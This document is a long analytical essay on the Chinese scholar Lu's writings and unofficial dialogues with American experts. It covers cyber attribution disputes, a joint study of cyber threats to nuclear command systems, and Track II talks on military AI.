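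Lu's example is the case against the five PLA officers, which doesn't fit his argument well because it concerned the kind of commercial theft that Xi renounced sixteen months later. The objection is weak even for ordinary espionage, since countries have long jailed the foreign spies they catch without claiming that international law forbids spying. His charge of a double standard is stronger, because Washington would hardly accept a Chinese trial of NSA staff for doing their jobs. One of Bateman's reasons for restraint is that other countries may copy the practice and name American operators.

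Nine months earlier, Lu had been much less tolerant of espionage. In *The Threat of American Intelligence Collection*, Lu (2021) asked the UN to "strictly limit" intelligence gathering in cyberspace and prohibit states from entering foreign networks to steal data. He also wanted a ban on collection at submarine cables, their landing points and the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. He wrote that Washington would have to stop its large-scale surveillance of China if it wanted a cybersecurity agreement with Beijing.

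Lu's two positions are compatible, because he could believe that the law allows spying now and should forbid it later. But he calls for the ban when he is responding to American spying, and says that current law allows spying when he is responding to American charges against Chinese officers. The broad ban he proposed would also outlaw operations like the theft of the federal personnel records, and he does not say whether Beijing would accept that.

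### Lu's four recommendations

Lu ends the chapter with four recommendations. He asks the two governments to reconsider whether public attribution works and to expand official dialogue on cybersecurity as a whole. If accusations continue, he wants agreed standards of evidence and a "buffer period" before the United States makes an accusation public, so that the two sides can talk first. He proposes a body within the UN framework, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to make attribution more legitimate and effective. He also wants officials and scholars to keep discussing attribution.

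The waiting period is the most practical of these ideas, and it is close to what Western governments already do. Levite and Lee found that these governments often say at first only that an unnamed state was responsible, partly to leave time for quiet diplomacy. But Lu does not say what China should do during the wait. Levite and Lee doubt that officials will hold back unless they get a credible alternative that addresses their concerns. They suggest that states could accept a duty to prevent, investigate and prosecute attacks from their own territory. Without a commitment of this kind, the wait would only give the accused state more time to prepare its denial.

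Lu also asks Washington to "guide and limit" harmful accusations by private parties. The US government could ask companies to consult it before they publish, but it could hardly order newspapers and security firms to stay quiet.

The UN body is harder to imagine, partly because Lu himself thinks nuclear-style inspection hardly works in cyberspace. A cyber agency would often need the accuser's secret intelligence, which few governments would give to an organisation whose members include their rivals. Xu Manshu, another SIIS scholar in the volume, proposes an international mechanism that would start with non-state attackers and prioritise attacks on vital services, such as those by ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment. This seems a better place to start, since governments have less reason to withhold information about criminals who do not work for them.

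In July 2022 Lu wrote again about how dialogue could survive these quarrels. ioXt Alliance's *The China-U.S. Cybersecurity Brawl* has no byline, but it closely matches the summary of an article on Lu's author page at China-US Focus. The article recommends limited, achievable goals, better-prepared talks and regular contact whatever the political climate. By that standard, Beijing made a mistake by suspending the working group over the 2014 indictment, although the article does not say so.

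### China becomes an accuser

In his March 2022 chapter, Lu wrote that China's government had never engaged in public attribution, apart from joining the condemnation of American surveillance after Snowden's disclosures. That September, China's national computer virus centre and the security company 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In *Rules of virtual engagement*, Lu (2022) described China's shift "from being the accused to the accuser" and predicted a long campaign of accusations by both countries.

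Lu says the change came about because Beijing now gave more importance to public attribution, which hardly explains it. Better technology is a likelier cause. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said China had become able to gather more evidence, according to SMU's *China strongly condemns US cyber-attack*. Zhang and Creemers, in *The Evolution of Chinese Perspectives on Cyber Deterrence and Attribution*, write that China used to maintain that tracing an attack was nearly impossible and that public accusations were hypocritical. They think China was probably investing heavily in forensics at the same time.

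Parts of the September article repeat, almost word for word, the conclusion Lu wrote with his American colleagues in March. In the joint text, insufficient evidence was a Chinese complaint about the United States, but in September Lu wrote more generally that public attribution "often fails to provide sufficient evidence". He no longer mentioned a waiting period or a UN body, and he did not ask whether China's new accusations met the standard he had set for American ones.

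Most of Lu's objections to American accusations also apply to China's. 360 sells security products, so it has the same commercial motive he saw in American firms. It also publishes reports jointly with state bodies, which makes it hard to tell a private accusation from an official one. China has also used domestic criminal law against state hackers. After investigators blamed the NSA for cyberattacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin, the city's police put three people they identified as NSA agents on a wanted list. Only the objection about unequal technical power has become weaker, because China now says it can trace American operations to a particular NSA unit.

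China's Ministry of State Security made one of its most serious accusations in October 2025. According to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), the ministry said it had "solid evidence" that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The Foreign Ministry later described the operation as preparation for possible disruption. As with many American accusations, outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind the charge. In *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, Weber (2025) urged Western countries to respond with more joint accusations. Lu had predicted this kind of contest.

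Washington had by then made similar charges against Chinese hackers. In May 2023, American agencies and Microsoft reported that a group they called Volt Typhoon had entered critical infrastructure in the United States and Guam, possibly to prepare for a later attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Volt Typhoon* (2023). A Chinese report also titled *Volt Typhoon* (2024) linked the group to cybercriminals and accused American agencies of inventing the story to get more money from Congress. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a secret meeting in December 2024, as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the newspaper's report "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report*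 (2025).

A second group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telecommunications networks to spy on Americans. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, distinguish this espionage from Volt Typhoon's possible preparation for a conflict. Lu seems to have published nothing on either group, although the conclusion he co-wrote in 2022 described the difference between collecting data and disrupting systems as especially important for the two countries to discuss.

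On 26 August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026). QScan found and infected internet-connected devices, and QTRouter sent attacks through those devices to hide the attacks' origin. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, reports that the department said a company in Nanjing operated the platforms and that the Ministry of State Security and the PLA were their main users. The targets included the Federal Reserve, NASA and the US Senate.

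Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said the next day that the announcement "lacks evidence". But the Americans had published an affidavit and obtained a court's authorisation for the seizures. That is more scrutiny than a press statement receives, but less than the cross-examination Lu wanted, because a court can authorise a seizure without hearing the other side. Lin also complained that Washington had never answered the charge about the time centre. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026) reported that another spokesperson called for "equal-footed dialogue" when the Justice Department made further remarks about Chinese hacking in October.

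## Lu's unofficial dialogues with American experts

In March 2017, while the official cyber dialogue was still running, Chinese and American experts met in Washington to discuss what might happen if hackers got into the systems that control nuclear weapons. SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment organised the project, and Lu was on the Chinese team. By the time the two institutes published *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* in April 2021, the official talks had lapsed. The paper is about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems a state uses to warn of attack and direct its nuclear forces.

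### How the two teams wrote the NC3 study

Lu wrote the study with Xu Manshu of SIIS, Li Bin of Tsinghua University and Yang Fan, a lawyer at Xiamen University. Their Carnegie co-authors were Ariel Levite, George Perkovich and Lyu Jinghua. For military expertise, the Carnegie team consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and a former Pentagon official for cyber policy. The Chinese team consulted scholars from the PLA's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons.

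The working groups met four times between 2017 and 2019, once in Washington and three times in Beijing. The institutes also held larger seminars in Shanghai and Beijing, and more than ten online. Levite and colleagues write that the experts in this Track II dialogue first made sure both governments would welcome the project, without asking them to endorse its findings. Both teams then consulted serving and former government experts as they wrote.

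Once they had a final English draft, the two teams translated it together and checked the Chinese version word by word. Translation can hide a disagreement, as with "confidence-building measures", a term whose Chinese translation Lu had written about in 2016.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for Carnegie's share of the work. SIIS received money from the Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF).

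### An intruder in the command network

In the study's main example, a state breaks into a rival's NC3 to spy, because it wants early warning of a nuclear attack or reassurance that none is coming. But spying requires the same access as sabotage. As one veteran cyber operator told the teams, "when you are in, you are in".

If the rival finds the intruder, its officials have to work out whether it is a malfunction, an accident or an attack, who is behind it, and what it has damaged. Even a long investigation rarely answers all these questions, and in a crisis officials may have very little time. If they think the intruder is about to cut the link between the country's leaders and its missiles, they will feel pressure to use the missiles while they still can. This could happen even if neither government wanted a war.

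The intruder may not know that it has entered a nuclear system. Satellites, radars and power supplies often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. China may already use one command system for both kinds of missile, and American defence officials have said that a planned network linking all their armed services will be "intertwined" with NC3. An attack meant to blind conventional forces could therefore look like the start of a strike on nuclear ones. A third country could also try to mislead both sides. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues pointing to North Korea, although investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia.

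Levite and colleagues think each side is likely to misjudge how much it alarms the other. China has far fewer warheads and fears that the United States could destroy them in a first strike, so it might take any intrusion as preparation for one. Chinese experts assume Washington knows that China could never disarm it, so they may underestimate how threatening Chinese spying would look to Americans. This is probably the study's most useful point, because outsiders would struggle to work it out without hearing how the other side reasons.

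The two teams used only public sources and describe no real case in which a break-in brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Their scenarios are plausible but give little idea of how likely that danger is.

### What the teams proposed

Some of the proposed measures require no agreement. Each government could require its hackers to get policy, technical, military, intelligence and legal approval before any operation that might affect the other's NC3, and it could do so in secret. The two governments could also declare that any attack on nuclear command systems, including a cyberattack, needs approval from the same authority that can order the use of nuclear weapons.

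The most ambitious proposal is for the two countries to pledge to stay out of the core of each other's NC3. They could agree on a general description of that core, or each could give the other a list of protected systems. They could also do without a list and agree that a state that found an intruder would notify the government it suspected, which would then have to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.

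Chinese participants generally liked the pledge, but most of the Americans found it unwise or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they did not want to give up a way of limiting its ability to escalate. They also doubted that Beijing would keep such a promise, and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. Without a list, a complaint about an intrusion would also tell the intruder that it had found something important.

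The two sides reversed roles on third parties. The Americans wanted each government to restrain hackers who work on its territory, under its direction or with its tools, while the Chinese experts doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. A promise not to attack early-warning satellites might be easier to agree on, since neither side would have to reveal what else is part of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system.

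Everyone agreed that the two governments should quickly start official talks on the subject, although some Chinese participants worried that the stronger side would gain more. The study also describes an older disagreement about where talks should start. Chinese officials want to build trust before dealing with concrete disputes, and until then they regard questions about their capabilities as another form of spying. American officials believe that countries build trust by taking concrete steps, often of self-restraint.

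Washington also wanted Beijing to acknowledge that China had offensive cyber capabilities, while Beijing wanted Washington to acknowledge that US capabilities were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Lu had argued under his own name that trust should come first, and did so again three months after the study appeared. Yet the project is some evidence for the American view. The experts started with one narrow problem and kept working on it while relations between their governments got worse. When the two institutes finished their next project, SIIS's president praised the "mutual trust" the teams had built as they worked. But scholars risk much less than governments if their trust is misplaced.

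### The joint recommendations on public attribution

That next project was the 2022 volume on public attribution (Levite et al.), which the teams produced in little more than half a year. They held video discussions, wrote drafts and commented on one another's chapters. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, explains in the foreword that they did not seek agreement on the individual chapters, so Lu's chapter represents only his own views. The conclusion was "broadly acceptable to all participants", but they did not negotiate each word. Lu is therefore less committed to it than to the NC3 study. The Hewlett Foundation funded Carnegie's part, and CUSEF again supported SIIS.

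The conclusion makes seven recommendations:

- An accuser should say which law, norm or agreement it thinks the other state has broken.
- Both countries should get better at tracing attacks.
- They should keep up a regular dialogue, and American officials should stop using harsh language about spying that the United States also does.
- They should agree on standards of careful hacking, so that operations do less accidental damage and leave fewer openings for criminals.
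- A state that suspects another should try complaining in private first.
- Governments should discuss what happens to a state that retaliates on weak evidence.
- The two countries should set up an international mechanism against ransomware.

Lu's chapter had made four recommendations. His call for more dialogue entered the joint text easily, but his demand for agreed standards of evidence was revised. Under the joint version, an accuser should provide evidence "proportionate to the severity of the retaliatory actions it plans to ...". This is more practical than a single standard, because a government that only issues a statement needs less evidence than one that imposes sanctions.

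The joint version kept Lu's waiting period but added an American condition. In Lu's chapter, Washington would delay its accusation, and China would have no particular duty in the meantime. The joint version requires the suspected state to investigate, report back and say what it has done to prevent a repeat. If that state shows no good will within a set time, the accuser can go public. According to the joint version, Washington could hardly be expected to accept even this without credible assurances that China would act on private complaints. The condition fills the main gap in Lu's proposal. Lu signed the joint version, but his article that September left out the waiting period.

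The joint text leaves out Lu's proposed UN body, pointing to the "great difficulties" of creating a formal international mechanism when states will not reveal their intelligence sources. It also leaves out his request that Washington limit accusations by private companies and the press. Instead, it tells Chinese officials that democratic governments have no monopoly on the truth and do not control who publishes it.

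### War games, AI and the RAND paper

Lu has also taken part in the Track II dialogue on AI between Brookings and CISS. Participants described how it works in a January 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos about how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said these memos weakened one argument for an arms race: that the other side does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead.

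Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, then introduced imaginary crises, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident. She wrote them so players could not tell which country had made the mistake. When the group met in person, Chinese and American experts sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

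Lu said the discussions during these games impressed him most. They helped him understand how a future conflict might develop. He came to think that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that could lead to escalation. Almost all the participants repeatedly insisted on human control. Lu concluded that countries should show restraint in developing and using military AI and urgently need rules for it.

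The moderator also asked him what cyber diplomacy could learn from AI. Lu said governments had spent years discussing how responsible states should behave in cyberspace, but they lacked the technology to verify anyone's behaviour and ended up accusing one another. He said people working on AI were more concerned with safety, a more technical subject on which it was easier to find common ground. "We all want to have a safe AI system," he said. He thought cyber diplomats should also pay more attention to technical questions.

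In 2021, Lu argued that because verification is difficult, the two countries must build trust through policy. By 2025, the same difficulty led him to look for technical problems on which they already agree, an approach close to the American position in the NC3 study. It also fits the history of the AI dialogue. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that mutual interest rather than mutual trust has kept that dialogue going.

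His comparison works less well for espionage, because governments gain from successful break-ins but not from losing control of their own AI. Better technology may help catch intruders, but they would still have a reason to try.

Later in 2025 Lu contributed a paper on technological competition to *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a report by the American research institute RAND. RAND has since withdrawn the report "for further review" and gives no reason on its website. A copy is still available elsewhere online, but it contains only a summary of Lu's paper. According to that summary, by Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), Lu sees China's pursuit of technological self-reliance mainly as a reaction to American restrictions. He warns that misunderstandings could escalate the rivalry if the two countries lack shared frameworks or ways to communicate.

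Lu also co-founded a Roundtable of Military Cyber Stability, according to CISS's profile of him, which gives no details of the roundtable's members or work. He has pressed the subject since 2015, when he first called for talks between the Chinese and American armed forces.

### Whether governments have listened

In May 2026, Lu was one of three guests on a Tsinghua podcast, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which devoted several minutes to the question "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" The published notes list the topics but not what Lu or the other guests said about them. In his 2022 chapter, Lu claimed only that continued contact between officials and between scholars could "help narrow some of the gaps".

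The best evidence that the unofficial dialogues had influence comes from the one on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American delegation to the dialogue, said at the 2025 webinar that the participants had found they shared this aim. He was proud that the presidents had endorsed it.

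That does not show that the scholars caused the agreement. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI that May, and neither president had much reason to want a machine making the decision. The dialogue may still have helped by assuring each government that the other would accept the principle.

There is less evidence that the two cyber studies influenced policy. SIIS's president wrote that the NC3 study had attracted "high attention" from policymakers and academics in both countries, but he was praising his own institute's work and named no measure that either government had adopted. In 2025, Mazarr and colleagues were still recommending that the two governments negotiate limits on cyber operations and give up technologies that would endanger each other's nuclear deterrent. In discussing Taiwan, they also wrote that Track II talks have varied greatly in influence and are worthwhile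 only with clear channels to senior officials.

Unofficial dialogues may now be able to feed their ideas into official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the May 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But in early September, the deputy director of CISS, Xiao (2026), still described the talks as forthcoming in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* and urged both sides to move quickly.

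### Objections to the dialogues

These are arguably not really meetings between private experts, because the Chinese participants depend on the state. SIIS advises the government that funds it, and the NC3 project went ahead only after the experts knew that Beijing would welcome it. The Chinese positions in the study mostly match official policy.

But Washington's approval mattered too, and several of the Americans were former officials. Close ties to government also make such a dialogue useful, since a Chinese scholar with no access to officials could neither explain their thinking nor pass anything on to them. The Chinese participants did accept some text that Beijing might not have chosen. The NC3 study suggests that China explain how it supervises its cyber operations, and reports American complaints about a "multiyear economic espionage campaign". The main problem with this dependence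 is that Americans cannot easily tell whether a Chinese colleague's concession is a personal opinion or a signal from the government.

CUSEF's money raises a similar worry. CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first chief executive after its return to China and later a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body. A foundation with such connections might want a respected American think tank to lend its name to Chinese arguments.

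The institutes' separate funding limits this danger. CUSEF supported SIIS, according to both forewords, and American foundations paid for Carnegie's work. The results were not especially favourable to Beijing, since the Americans rejected the pledge that Chinese participants wanted most and Lu's proposed UN body was dropped. SIIS already depended on the Chinese state, so the grant adds little to doubts about its independence. CUSEF may still have influenced which subjects SIIS could afford to study, but the published texts don't show whether it did.

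The hardest objection to answer is that talks can replace action. Two years after the NC3 study appeared, the United States accused Chinese hackers of the Volt Typhoon intrusions into critical infrastructure. The study had warned about this kind of operation, in which an intruder enters power supplies or other systems that nuclear forces may also rely on. If the accusation is right, four years of discussion did not dissuade Chinese hackers from entering these systems.

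Liu Chong, a Chinese expert, attended a separate Track II dialogue on nuclear weapons when it resumed in person in March 2024. He found that earlier points of consensus among scholars were weakening. American scholars had previously said that the United States could accept being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, but a prominent American would now accept retaliation with only a few warheads, not dozens or hundreds. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* contains a translation of Liu's essay, with an introduction by Yuan.

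The unofficial talks did not displace official ones, however. Beijing left the cyber working group over the 2014 indictment, and it suspended official nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. At the Brookings webinar, Xiao admitted that political tension had limited what the AI dialogue achieved, but argued that scholars should do the research while their governments are not ready to talk. The two teams had already published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, which official negotiators could use.
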